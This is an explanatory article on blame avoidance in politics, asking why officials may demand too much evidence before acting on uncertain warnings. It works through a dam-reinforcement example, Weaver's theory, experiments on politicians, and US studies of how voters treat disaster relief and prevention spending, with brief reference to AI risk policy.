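# Blame avoidance and political incentives to wait for certainty before acting on risk

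## The choice between acting and waiting on an uncertain warning

Blame avoidance is officeholders' effort to escape being held responsible for losses, even if it means worse policy or giving up credit they could have won. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, often in connection with cuts to welfare benefits. It can also affect how governments respond to risk. An official who receives an uncertain warning may spend heavily on a threat that never appears, or wait and then face a disaster, and voters may punish either choice. Some scholars argue that voters are often more likely to punish needless action than a failure to act, and that officials therefore ask for more proof of danger than the public interest warrants.

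Governments now have to choose whether to act or wait on uncertain warnings about artificial intelligence. An AI danger signal is a test result, incident or expert warning suggesting that an AI system could cause serious harm. Such signals are often ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not established that the models would do so, either.

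### Four outcomes and a benchmark

Suppose a minister is responsible for a large dam above a city. Engineers report that readings from the gauges in its foundation have begun to drift. The rock under the dam may be moving, or the gauges may be wearing out, and the engineers cannot promise to know which before the spring floods. Reinforcing the dam would cost 1 billion dollars and remove the danger entirely, while a collapse would cost 50 billion.

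The minister can act or wait, and the threat may or may not be real, so there are four possible outcomes. Weather forecasters have long used the same scheme to decide when a warning is worth acting on. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) describes it using a cost C for the precaution and a loss L for an event that catches people unprepared.

| | The threat is real | The threat is not real |
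|---|---|---|
| **The official acts** | Hit: costs C | False alarm: costs C |
| **The official waits** | Miss: costs L | Correct rejection: costs nothing |

A false alarm is costly action against a threat that turns out not to be real, and a miss is inaction against a threat that turns out to be real.

Let p be the probability that the dam will fail if the minister leaves it alone. Reinforcing it costs C whether or not it would have failed. Waiting costs L if the dam fails, so on average it costs p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson tell users of weather forecasts that a precaution costing a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. For the dam, C/L is 1 billion divided by 50 billion, or 2 per cent.

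A decision-maker's evidence threshold is the probability of harm above which they act. C/L is the threshold that would serve the public on average, so it is the benchmark for judging officials who use a different one. An official who weighs expected votes instead of C and L, for example, might do so.

Anyone who follows a low benchmark on rare and severe threats will mostly produce false alarms. Suppose twenty ministers in twenty countries each receive a report in which engineers put the chance of a dam collapsing at 5 per cent, well above the threshold. If all of them reinforce their dams, they spend 20 billion dollars in total. If all of them wait, one dam on average collapses, at a cost of 50 billion. Reinforcing is clearly right, even though about nineteen of the twenty will have spent a billion dollars on a dam that would have stood anyway. A false alarm is therefore no proof of a bad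 decision, and voters who treat it as proof will punish officials for making the choice that served the public best.

Few precautions avert the whole loss, so the rule needs some adjustment for real decisions. If reinforcement removed only half of the expected damage, the minister would be paying 1 billion to save 25 billion, and the threshold would rise to 4 per cent. C and L must also include harms that have no price, such as deaths on one side and lost liberties on the other, and people who agree on the probability may still disagree about how much those harms matter.

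A government may reasonably care more about avoiding ruinous losses than about minimising its average loss over many decisions. In a worked example, Stephenson takes a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty and costs ten times as much as protection against it. Average loss is lowest when the warning system raises an alarm on about 8 per cent of the days when nothing happens, but losses in the worst months are lowest when it does so on about 23 per cent. A public that fears catastrophe should therefore accept more false alarms than it would if the aim were to minimise average loss.

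The rarer the danger, however, the stronger the case for waiting, because a given warning is less likely to lift the probability above 2 per cent. If only one dam in a thousand of this type fails in the relevant period, drifting gauges justify the expense only if they are about twenty times as common in failing dams as in sound ones. If they are only ten times as common, the probability of failure stays near 1 per cent, and the minister should wait. Stephenson's general condition has the same form and also becomes harder to meet as the event becomes rarer. A demand for better evidence about a rare catastrophe may therefore be sound, and a low threshold does not oblige anyone to act on every alarm.

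An underreaction is a response too small for the risk as it could be judged at the time, and an overreaction is one too large, though people often apply both terms with hindsight. If the engineers had good reason to put the chance of collapse at 1 per cent, then by these calculations a minister who waits does not underreact, even if the dam later fails.

### The argument in premises

Officials who respond to blame weigh this choice differently. According to *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020), an incumbent who fails to act before a disaster loses re-election, but voters may also punish a precaution that they later judge wasteful. The argument that these incentives make officials wait too long has four premises.

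1. Officeholders try to minimise blame before they seek credit.
2. People see what prevention costs, and they do not see what it achieves.
3. Observers punish a false alarm more reliably than a miss for which the official has an excuse.
4. Officials foresee all this.

If the premises hold, then officials require more evidence than the benchmark does, and they choose to behave in ways that will make their waiting excusable.

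The claim that politicians are driven more by avoiding blame for unpopular actions than by claiming credit, or trying to get people to attribute benefits to them, goes back to the political scientist R. Kent Weaver. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), he derived it from voters' negativity bias, their tendency to notice, remember and act on losses more than on gains of equal size. One result, in his account, is that politicians give up discretion even where keeping it would offer them good chances of credit. It would count against his argument if officials regularly held on to dangerous decisions because success would bring applause, or if voters rewarded gains as strongly as they punished losses of the same size.

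Even people who value prevention cannot see its benefit, which is harm that did not happen. If the minister reinforces the dam and it stands, the city has a bill and a standing dam, just as it would if the rock had never moved. Henry Kissinger, writing before he became US national security adviser in 1969, used the term "problem of conjecture" for a related difficulty, that statesmen have to act on assessments they cannot prove at the time. The Strategist's *Conception and conjecture in statecraft* (2024) applies the idea to deterrence, whose success people can only conjecture, and over a longer period than politicians usually have to show results.

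The premise about visibility would fail if voters rewarded officials for preventing a disaster as readily as they reward them for relief afterwards. It is also weaker when a neighbouring dam of the same design, left alone, collapses and shows everyone what the spending prevented, or when nobody notices a precaution's costs because they are hidden deep in a budget or spread across millions of people. And if nobody can tell whether the dam would have failed, nobody can prove that the minister wasted the money. Invisible benefits therefore explain why an official earns little credit for prevention, but they do not by themselves explain why the official should expect blame.

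The argument that blame avoidance leads officials to wait depends on an accountability asymmetry, a difference between the blame an official expects for a false alarm and the blame expected for a miss. This asymmetry can favor either acting or waiting. The argument assumes that it often favors waiting, because a miss can pass as excusable inaction, which observers forgive after the harm occurs because the evidence was unclear or several people shared the responsibility. For example, a minister who waited can say that the gauges were known to be unreliable and that the engineers disagreed, while a minister who spent a billion on precautions is on record as having approved the spending.

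A limited term in office may also protect an official who waits. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a legal analysis of experiments that carry a small chance of disaster, quotes the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who expects politicians with limited terms to discount unlikely disasters steeply because they will probably have left office before one could hurt their careers. The drawbacks of a precaution, however, are felt during the current term.

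This premise is the most exposed to contrary evidence. It would fail if voters, courts and inquiries punished misses as reliably as false alarms, even where the earlier evidence was unclear and responsibility was shared. The severity of punishment also matters, as well as its likelihood. A collapse that kills thousands might end a minister's career, while a wasted billion would only embarrass them, and a small chance of ruin can deter more than a large chance of embarrassment. Where blame for a miss is likely and severe, the same desire to avoid blame would push an official towards overreaction.

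Even if the asymmetry in blame is real, it affects officials' decisions only if they anticipate it. One could test whether they do by comparing officials who will face voters again with officials who will not, such as those in a final term. If both groups act on equally strong evidence when the stakes are the same, expected blame at the polls probably doesn't drive their decisions. The test is imperfect because officials in a final term may still care about their party, later career or reputation. A similar pattern could also arise without foresight if voters remove officials who act early, since those who remain will tend to be the ones who wait.

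The conclusion has two parts, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. An official might raise the threshold for acting from 2 per cent to 20 per cent and underreact to every risk in between. The official might instead avoid applying any threshold, through agenda limitation or buck-passing. Agenda limitation is keeping a choice that would bring blame from coming up for decision, as when the minister leaves the gauge report off the cabinet's agenda. Buck-passing is handing such a choice to another person, body or level of government, as when the minister refers the report to a regional water authority. Both tactics may leave no recorded refusal to act, which makes the conduct hard to find in the historical record and hard to blame.

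The size of the effect does not follow from the premises. Officials under pressure to wait may also care about the city, and a minister with strong convictions or a safe seat could reinforce the dam despite that pressure.

### Other reasons why officials wait

An official may demand more evidence for reasons unrelated to avoiding blame, and observers can find it hard to tell these motives apart.

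The minister may simply not understand the risk, perhaps because the gauge report never reached the right desk or because the minister read "5 per cent" as "no". Such misjudgement need not be a personal failing. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* quotes experimenters who suspected in 1993 that people sometimes give tiny probabilities of extreme disaster less weight than their expected value warrants. A clearer briefing should help a minister who misunderstands the risk, but it may do little for one who fears blame. That minister might even find it unwelcome, since a clear written warning removes the best excuse for missing the danger. Evidence of what officials believed in private helps distinguish the two cases, because ignorance cannot explain inaction by officials who thought the danger serious.

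Industry influence is harder to separate from fear of blame. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is irreplaceable in policymaking, but point out that calls for a high standard of proof also served to protect industry by delaying regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. A captured official wants what the industry wants. That can be delay, but an official captured by a construction firm that stood to win the contract for the dam would want to reinforce it at once. Fear of blame should produce delay even where no organised interest profits from it. The two can also work together, because when an industry pays to create doubt about a hazard, officials can later cite the unclear evidence as their excuse for waiting.

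Finally, the minister may be right to wait, because the probability may be below the benchmark or a firmer answer may be on its way. When a decision is hard to reverse, an official can gain by postponing it until more is known. This gain, called the value of waiting, can justify holding back even when p is above C/L. Bengio and colleagues see a dilemma for AI policy, since governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The previous edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that it might be too late for any mitigation after a sudden leap in capabilities.

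An official's actions during a delay can help distinguish justified waiting from the search for an excuse. A minister who expects to learn something has reason to order better gauges, set a date for the decision and name the reading at which work will begin. Casper and colleagues similarly want AI regulation to aim first at finding and studying the risks. Such steps are not sure evidence that a delay is justified, because commissioning a study is also a common way to put off a decision. Announcing a date and a trigger beforehand is better evidence of good faith, because it makes a later failure to act much harder to excuse.

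## Why officeholders try harder to avoid blame than to earn credit

An officeholder may want to make good policy, earn credit or avoid blame. Weaver started from these three motives, which lead to different decisions when gains and losses fall on different people. Suppose the dam has a 5 per cent chance of failing, so that reinforcing it averts an expected loss of 2.5 billion dollars at a cost of 1 billion. The work would empty the reservoir for a season, and farmers who irrigate from it would bear 300 million of that cost. Firms in the minister's own region would gain 400 million from the contracts.

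A minister who cares only about good policy compares gains of 2.5 billion with losses of 1 billion and reinforces the dam. A credit claimer ignores gains and losses spread too thinly for voters to notice, compares the firms' gain of 400 million with the farmers' loss of 300 million, and also reinforces it. A blame avoider gives the farmers' loss extra weight. If, for illustration, a dollar lost counts as much as two dollars gained, the farmers' loss counts as 600 million against the firms' 400 million, and the minister leaves the dam as it is. In Weaver's account, someone motivated only by avoiding blame tries to keep concentrated losses small, even if that means giving up larger gains.

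An officeholder who wants credit also wants discretion, because voters thank the person who decided, while one who wants to avoid blame may prefer a fixed rule. Hinterleitner and Sager's *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (2016) mentions indexing, which automatically adjusts a policy for inflation. Legislators who index pensions lose the chance to announce increases but no longer have to defend the size of each one. Someone who wants good policy would keep discretion where judgement improves the result and give it up elsewhere.

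Officeholders who seek credit like to lead on popular causes, while those who want to avoid blame prefer to let someone else go first. When a warning is uncertain, the first official to demand action has the most to explain if the threat turns out not to be real.

Weaver claimed that most officeholders minimise blame but only "satisfice" on credit and good policy, meaning that they settle for a result that is good enough. He argued that "those who fail to avoid blame are likely to find themselves unemployed." An official who has lost office can pursue neither credit nor good policy. Officials may therefore hold sincere, strong views on policy and still fit Weaver's claim, if they act on those views mainly where blame does not threaten them.

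Elections can make losses matter more than gains even if voters weigh the two equally. An incumbent who expects 53 per cent of the vote would lose office if support fell by four points, but a four-point rise would not change the result. A candidate who expects 47 per cent has the opposite incentive and may take a gamble to win more support. Blame avoidance should therefore be strongest among incumbents whose lead is small enough for a scandal to erase.

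### Situations that generate blame

Weaver described four situations in which avoiding blame tends to become an official's main concern. In the first, constituents are in a zero-sum conflict, so one group's gain is another's loss. In the second, every option seriously harms some constituents. In the third, opinion is overwhelmingly on one side, so an official gains little by agreeing and may lose a lot by dissenting. In the fourth, the official's own interests or convictions conflict with those of constituents, as when legislators vote on their own pay.

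A costly precaution against an uncertain threat can fall under any of these, depending on what the public knows and believes. To a minister who has read the gauge report, both options look harmful, since reinforcing the dam costs a billion and leaving it alone puts a city at risk. But if nobody else has read the report, voters see no danger in leaving the dam alone, and only reinforcing it can cause a quarrel. The farmers would then resist their loss, while the city would not know it had any reason to be grateful. A minister convinced of the danger would be acting on a personal conviction against what appears to be the constituents' interest.

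This changes once the city learns about the drifting gauges. Its residents and the farmers are then in open conflict, and waiting also carries a visible risk. If a similar dam then collapses abroad, public opinion may favour reinforcement so strongly that the minister hardly dares refuse. The political situation can thus change within weeks, even though the cost of the precaution and the probability of disaster stay the same.

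The history of asbestos in the United States suggests that such shifts can also take decades. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* compares federal asbestos policy from the 1920s to the 1980s with a model in which legislators move between open credit claiming, concealed credit claiming, and early and full-scale blame avoidance as conditions change. In the model, public perceptions limit what legislators can do, but legislators also shape those perceptions by making information easier or harder to obtain. The American record fits the model's predictions. On this view, Weaver's ranking of the motives holds better at some stages of a hazard's history than at others.

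### Whether voters weigh losses more than gains

Much of Weaver's evidence for negativity bias came from American elections. Bloom and Price (1975), in *Voter Response to Short-Run Economic Conditions*, studied votes for Congress over time and found that voters punished parties for economic downturns but did not reward them equally for prosperity.

Weaver also drew on midterm elections, in which the president's party usually loses ground, possibly because discontented people are more likely to vote. After each of the six midterms from 1946 to 1966, Gallup asked people whether they had voted and whether they approved of the president. In all six surveys, independents outside the South, where many seats had no real contest, reported higher turnout if they disapproved than if they approved. The gap was 22 percentage points in 1962 but only 1 point in 1966. Across independents and supporters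 of both parties, disapprovers reported higher turnout in 14 of 18 comparisons.

Among the president's own supporters, the pattern was much weaker. In 1954 and 1958, those who approved of the president were more likely to vote than those who disapproved, by 30 and 19 percentage points, although the surveys included only 16 and 39 disapprovers in that group. Loyal voters who are unhappy with their own side may stay at home. The surveys therefore support negative voting mainly among people outside the president's party. They cannot establish whether disapproval caused anyone to vote, because people who follow politics closely may be both more critical and more likely to vote.

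Later research suggests that voters do sometimes reward success. In *Economic Determinants of Electoral Outcomes*, Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier (2000) reviewed a large body of work on elections in the world's democracies and concluded that good times keep parties in office while bad times remove them. This is compatible with Weaver's theory if voters punish bad times more strongly than they reward good ones, but the evidence for that is mixed. Owen (2008) reports in *The Negativity Bias and The Effect of Policy Change* that scholars have found this asymmetry in studies of whole electorates, but tend not to find it when they survey individuals about the economy.

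Both findings could be correct. Voters who think the economy has improved may reward the government as strongly as voters who think it has worsened punish it. But if newspapers cover recessions more heavily than recoveries, more people will notice the bad years, and the electorate as a whole will react more to them. Ministers would then have strong reason to care which losses become news.

Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, points to recent findings that voters do not systematically punish governments for cutting welfare benefits. The theory would lead us to expect punishment, because these cuts impose concentrated losses on people who know what they have lost. Blame avoidance may itself explain the findings, if governments cut only where they felt safe or hid the cuts well enough to escape punishment. Governments may also have been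 more afraid than they needed to be, since officeholders, as Hinterleitner and Sager observe, respond to the threat they perceive, whether or not it is real. Unfounded fear could be as strong a deterrent to action as justified fear, though evidence that voters are forgiving might reduce only unfounded fear.

### Experiments on serving politicians

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the same decision tasks to serving politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They concluded that the politicians were at least as prone as the citizens to common decision-making errors.

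One task was the "Asian disease" problem, a classic test of how wording affects decisions. In its standard form, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Some respondents read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and others in terms of deaths. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports the results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. Among politicians, 41 per cent chose the gamble when the wording stressed lives saved, and 80 per cent did when it stressed deaths. Among citizens, the shares were 36 and 71 per cent.

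This result suggests a reason for waiting that is unrelated to blame. A minister may see reinforcement as a certain loss of 1 billion dollars and waiting as a gamble that will probably cost nothing, and people tend to gamble when they see only losses. The same minister might choose to reinforce after hearing that it would make the city safe for certain. The comparison has limits, because people often treat a 5 per cent chance differently from a one-in-three chance, and a small chance of a very large loss can make them more cautious.

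Another task described a government loan programme that had returned less than promised. The responsible department wanted another 100 million dollars and projected that it would recover both the new money and the shortfall. Of 382 politicians, 84 per cent voted to continue, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to keep spending because of past losses. But a person who trusted the projection would also vote to continue, and politicians' support did not rise with the size of the loss. It was 81 per cent when the shortfall was 200 million and 86 per cent when it was 50 million, a difference that was not statistically significant.

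The experimenters also found that 67 per cent of politicians and 64 per cent of citizens chose whichever of two economic plans was presented as existing policy. Such a preference would favour leaving a dam alone, but the difference between the groups is too small to show that it is stronger among politicians.

The experiments also varied how accountable the politicians would feel. In the loan task, for example, some read that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know how they would vote. If fear of blame governed their choices, greater accountability should have changed them clearly, perhaps by driving politicians towards existing policy. Under high accountability, 65 per cent kept the existing plan, compared with 70 per cent under low accountability. In the disease task, 54 per cent gambled under high accountability and 60 per cent under low. None of the differences,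 including the one in the loan task, was statistically significant.

That is weak evidence against Weaver, since a politician answering a hypothetical question has no career at stake, and reading a sentence about reporters may not feel much like facing them. The tasks show that politicians share several biases with the public, some of which favour inaction. But nobody had to choose between winning credit and escaping blame, so his ranking of the two motives remains largely untested. *In a league of their own*, a chapter on politicians' judgement, also reports that studies disagree on how similar politicians and the public are, with some finding mostly similarities, others mostly differences, and others something in between.

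### Avoiding blame before it arises

Hinterleitner and Sager argue that researchers should study reactive and anticipatory blame avoidance separately. Reactive blame avoidance takes place in public after an event has drawn accusations, as when a politician explains away a scandal. Anticipatory blame avoidance aims to keep a potentially damaging matter off the political agenda, and to leave the official in a better position if it gets there anyway.

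In their scheme, an official's overall risk is b × c, where b is the chance that a matter becomes a public cause for blame and c is the chance that the official then suffers for it. A minister who ignores the gauge report might face a b of 40 per cent and a c of 50 per cent, for an overall risk of 20 per cent. Ordering a two-year study might lower b to 20 per cent, because the newspapers lose interest, and c to 25 per cent, because the minister can point to the study. The minister's risk would then fall to 5 per cent, though the dam would be as likely to collapse as before.

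Waiting for certainty is therefore an anticipatory form of blame avoidance. The official chooses it while the threat is still uncertain and before any disaster has occurred. The official may later cite the demand for better evidence as a public defence, but the decision that exposes the city comes earlier. In an example from Hinterleitner and Sager, officials deciding on early parole for potentially dangerous criminals similarly rely on expert commissions to back up their decisions.

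An official who prepares for blame by making a decision less visible, or by letting others make it, also gives up the credit if it turns out well. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect officials to put more effort into anticipatory blame avoidance where crises are common and politics is heated, and less in calmer fields. To do this, officials also need enough information to see trouble coming and enough formal authority to reassign responsibility for it.

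### Safe seats, accepted blame and forced action

Hinterleitner and Sager accept that politicians who consider their electoral or institutional position very safe may not feel threatened by an unpopular measure. But even in a safe seat, a minister who is blamed can lose a promotion, a reputation or the chance to carry out other policies.

Sheffer and colleagues have some evidence on electoral safety from a task about patience. Politicians could build a community centre within six months for 10 million dollars, or wait two years for a larger sum. Those who read that an election was coming asked for 14.65 million on average before they would wait. The rest asked for 14.00 million, and the difference was not statistically significant. If fear of losing office made politicians impatient, the prospect of an election should have affected vulnerable members most. The average rose by 0.34 million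 among vulnerable members and by 1.00 million among safer ones. These differences were too uncertain to show that safety mattered in either direction, and impatience is at best loosely related to blame avoidance.

*Pass the buck or the buck stops here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2021) found in survey experiments that elected executives who took responsibility after a crisis kept more public support than those who shifted it to others. Accepting responsibility also improved people's view of them as leaders. A minister who understood this might worry less about having to defend a precaution that proved unnecessary. But the finding concerns how executives respond after something has gone wrong, and Miller and Reeves add that executives are still better off when no crisis occurs. It does not show that voters would reward a minister for taking a precaution that provokes a dispute.

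Weaver's own theory poses a more serious problem for the argument about waiting. He expected politicians to jump on the bandwagon when opinion is overwhelmingly on one side, and that side may favour action. He drew on the American campaign against drugs in September 1986, when the House of Representatives passed a $6 billion package of measures. A member with doubts about such a package has good reason to vote for it anyway, because opponents could present a vote against it as indifference to drugs. Drug regulators who hold back a useful medicine for fear of approving a harmful one are also avoiding blame, but they do so by demanding more evidence of safety.

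Negativity bias therefore does not always lead officeholders to wait. If the gauge report leaks and frightened residents protest in the streets, the minister may reinforce the dam even though the engineers put the chance of collapse below the benchmark.

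## Whether voters reward prevention

The argument that officials have an incentive to wait for certainty rests partly on the premise that they earn little credit for prevention, because its benefit goes unseen. Most tests of this premise come from disasters in the United States, where the government funds both disaster preparation and aid to victims, so researchers can compare how voters respond to each.

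### Why prevention may earn no credit

A household that gets a cheque after a flood knows what it received and who sent it. The same household can value a flood wall only by estimating the damage it would have suffered without one. Partial protection is even harder to value. If a wall reduces flood damage from $100 million to $80 million, voters see the $80 million and may conclude that the wall failed.

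The benefit of prevention may arrive only after the official who funded it has left office. A whole city shares the protection, whereas disaster relief often goes to particular people, who have a reason to remember it. Journalists are also more likely to report a rescue than routine levee repairs, so many voters may never learn that the government spent money on prevention.

Some voters may not think the government deserves credit for preparing for disasters. For *Public Attribution of Responsibility for Disaster Preparedness across Three Levels of Government*, Wehde and Nowlin surveyed residents of US counties along the South Atlantic and Gulf coasts, who assigned governments only limited responsibility for preparing for hurricanes. Someone who sees preparation as mainly a matter for households has little reason to reward a president for it.

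### Relief and preparedness in presidential elections

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether either kind of spending wins votes. They matched results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending and disaster damage in the 3,141 counties and county equivalents of the United States, leaving out Alaska, which does not report results by county.

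They used the government's descriptions of federal programmes to sort spending into relief and preparedness. Relief was spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness was spending beforehand, such as flood control works, protection against beach erosion, and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. For each election, they calculated how much each county had received per person over the previous three years. Their main analysis left out a programme of grants to fire departments that grew rapidly after the September 2001 attacks and mostly concerned terrorism.

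Healy and Malhotra then estimated whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose. They used county and year fixed effects to remove the influence of anything constant about a county, such as its exposure to hurricanes, and anything that affected the whole country at once, such as a recession. They also controlled for disaster damage and for the party's share of the county's vote at the previous election.

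When relief spending in a county rose from 1 dollar per person to 10, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. At that estimated rate, one extra vote cost about 27,000 dollars in relief.

Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. If voters had rewarded it as they rewarded relief spending, an extra dollar per person would have gained the incumbent party about 0.22 points. The estimated effect was slightly below zero, with a margin of error that allows for a gain of at most about 0.03 points.

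Federal spending shifted towards what voters rewarded. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election, while preparedness fell from $1.41 to $0.53. Healy and Malhotra interviewed officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who attributed the shift partly to criticism that focused on failures to help victims after disasters such as Hurricane Andrew in 1992. If the officials were right, fear of blame helped to shift money towards relief.

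This matters more because preparedness appears to be good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated how preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles affected damage in the next cycle. One per cent more spending was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage. Nationally, 1 per cent of preparedness spending over two cycles was $6.7 million, and 0.105 per cent of the damage in an average cycle was $49.4 million, which implies about $7.37 of averted damage for each dollar spent.

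That figure covers a single cycle, but a levee protects people for longer. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the money could have earned 4 per cent a year elsewhere and that preparedness loses 6 per cent of its effect each year. On those assumptions, a dollar of spending is worth about 5 dollars in the first cycle, 3.40 in the second, and less in each later cycle, for a total of about 15 dollars. In terms of the benchmark for the dam, the expected loss averted was about fifteen times the cost.

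The estimate is rough, with a margin of error that runs from under 2 dollars to about 13 in a single cycle. It is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and if officials funded the most urgent ones first, the next project would do less good. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* cites expert estimates of 4 to 15 dollars, and preparedness would be a good investment anywhere in that range.

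### What the county results leave open

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure", but votes alone do not show what people want or know. A voter who would reward flood control but does not know of any may vote the same way as one who does not care about it.

Few voters can have noticed a programme that cost about a dollar per person over three years. Voters probably did not notice the expense either, and they did not clearly punish presidents for it. The county results therefore suggest that prevention earns no credit, but they do not support the other half of the premise, that voters resent paying for it.

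Voters may not have rewarded preparedness spending because almost none of it was paid to them directly, rather than because it was preventive. Healy and Malhotra separated relief paid to individuals from relief for collective purposes, such as clearing debris, and found that only the payments to individuals won votes. Just 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals.

Healy and Malhotra found little support for three other explanations. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president to thank is probably not the main reason they fail to reward preparedness. Relief in the last year before an election had much the same effect as relief over three years, which counts against the idea that voters respond only to recent events. There was also no sign that voters rewarded preparedness projects when they were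 large. However, Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters rewarded the projects they had heard about.

The finding on relief also has a weakness. Presidents sent more relief to counties that already supported their party, about 1.8 per cent more for each extra percentage point of the party's previous vote share. Healy and Malhotra controlled for that share, but a county that was swinging towards the president for other reasons might also have attracted more relief. Their results may not hold for other offices, since their Senate estimates were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

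### What Americans say they want

For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, weighting the answers to resemble the adult population. In 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Clear majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. By 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, the share putting prevention first had fallen by about 5 points but was still a large majority.

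Support for putting prevention first mostly survived counterarguments. Gilens and colleagues showed respondents nine reasons to put prevention first and ten reasons to put relief first. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the reasons for prevention and 0.72 among people who had also read the reasons for relief. Respondents rated one concern fourth among the ten reasons for relief: officials can misspend prevention money more easily because its results are harder to see. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty have modelled this concern formally.

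Before mentioning either policy, the researchers asked respondents to write down their thoughts about spending on disasters. Without prompting, about 30 per cent brought up prevention and 33 per cent brought up relief.

Bechtel and Mannino's *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (2021) had found opinion more evenly divided. They asked 2,618 Americans to split $100 million between disaster preparation and relief, and the median respondent gave about $48 million to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino sought to explain opposition to such investment, but Gilens and colleagues interpret the same figure as support because it far exceeds the share that preparation actually receives. Healy and Malhotra's figures put preparedness at about 6 per cent of federal spending on preparedness and relief.

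Wording may account for part of the gap between the surveys' results. Gilens and colleagues gave people the option of spending in advance "to prevent" disasters, which implies that the spending will work, while Bechtel and Mannino asked only about "preparing". An official with an uncertain warning cannot promise that a disaster is coming or that a precaution would prevent it.

Bechtel and Mannino also described a river that floods once every ten years and a dam that would reduce the damage by 20 million dollars, and they varied the dam's price at random. On a ten-point scale, support averaged 6.3 when the dam cost 14 million dollars and 6.8 when it cost 2 million. Because a sevenfold difference in price changed support by only half a point, many people seem to approve of prevention in principle without closely weighing its costs against its benefits.

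Telling people how much preparation could save also had a modest effect. Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in 2005, from 100 billion dollars to 7 billion. Those respondents allocated about 5 million dollars more of the 100 million to preparation than the others did. The effect was similar among Republicans and Democrats.

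People who had lived through a disaster did not clearly give more to preparation than people who had not, whether Bechtel and Mannino relied on people's own accounts or on records of injuries and damage in their counties. More patient people gave somewhat more.

### Whether survey answers predict votes

Approval of prevention matters to an incumbent only if it affects votes, so Gilens and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a governor running for re-election. Each respondent rated a governor who had increased spending on prevention and one who had not, and did the same for relief, in varying order. The increases came with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes.

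Increasing prevention spending raised the governor's average rating by 0.129 on a scale from 0 (definitely would not vote for the governor) to 1 (definitely would), while increasing relief raised it by 0.039. The share who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters in real elections rewarded relief but not prevention. Their result and the experiment's could both be right. Relief won votes through payments to individuals, and few people rating an imaginary governor would have pictured themselves receiving one. Participants in the experiment also knew exactly what the governor had done about prevention and almost nothing else, whereas real voters have to hear about the spending and then weigh it against the candidate's party, the economy and much else. The experiment is good evidence that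 voters would look kindly on prevention if they noticed it, but weak evidence of how many votes an official would gain.

Respondents read that the governor had spent money to prepare for a future disaster "before it occurs". This wording implied that the disaster was certain to come, so the governor faced no risk of a false alarm.

Gilens and colleagues then looked at actual votes and found twelve state ballot measures on preventing natural disasters between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures had referred eleven of these to voters at general elections. Voters passed nine of those eleven, or 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of all such referendums from 1990 to 2016. These results make it hard to argue that voters dislike prevention.

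The sample is small, however, and legislatures choose what to put to voters and when. Some of the measures were only loosely preventive. One in Louisiana let the state draw on a reserve fund for the costs of disasters that the federal government had already declared. Seven of the twelve were proposals to borrow money, which postpones the cost. The only one that would have raised a tax, a 2022 California proposal to pay for zero-emission vehicles and wildfire prevention, failed with 43 per cent of the vote.

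Gilens and colleagues could compare a poll with an election result in only one case, California's Proposition 1E of 2006, which provided about 4 billion dollars for flood control. Two weeks before the election, about 60 per cent of likely voters with an opinion supported it, and 64 per cent then voted for it. Healy and Malhotra use the same proposition to make the less hopeful point that large-scale action followed only after Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, although experts had called the state's flood defences a "ticking time bomb" that January. The proposition's supporters cited the hurricane in their ballot argument.

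Polls thus seem a fair guide to whether voters will approve a preventive measure put to them, but they are a much poorer guide to whether voters will reward the politician responsible, which is what matters most to an incumbent.

Some politicians may even have lost votes for taking preventive positions. In *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation after hurricanes hit their districts, and that this shift was associated with a penalty at later elections. The shift occurred mainly among members with safe seats, who could most easily lose some votes and still win. But environmental regulation divides Americans by party, and its costs fall on groups that notice them, so voters might not penalize politicians in the same way for supporting a flood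 wall.

### Indifference, ignorance or misreading

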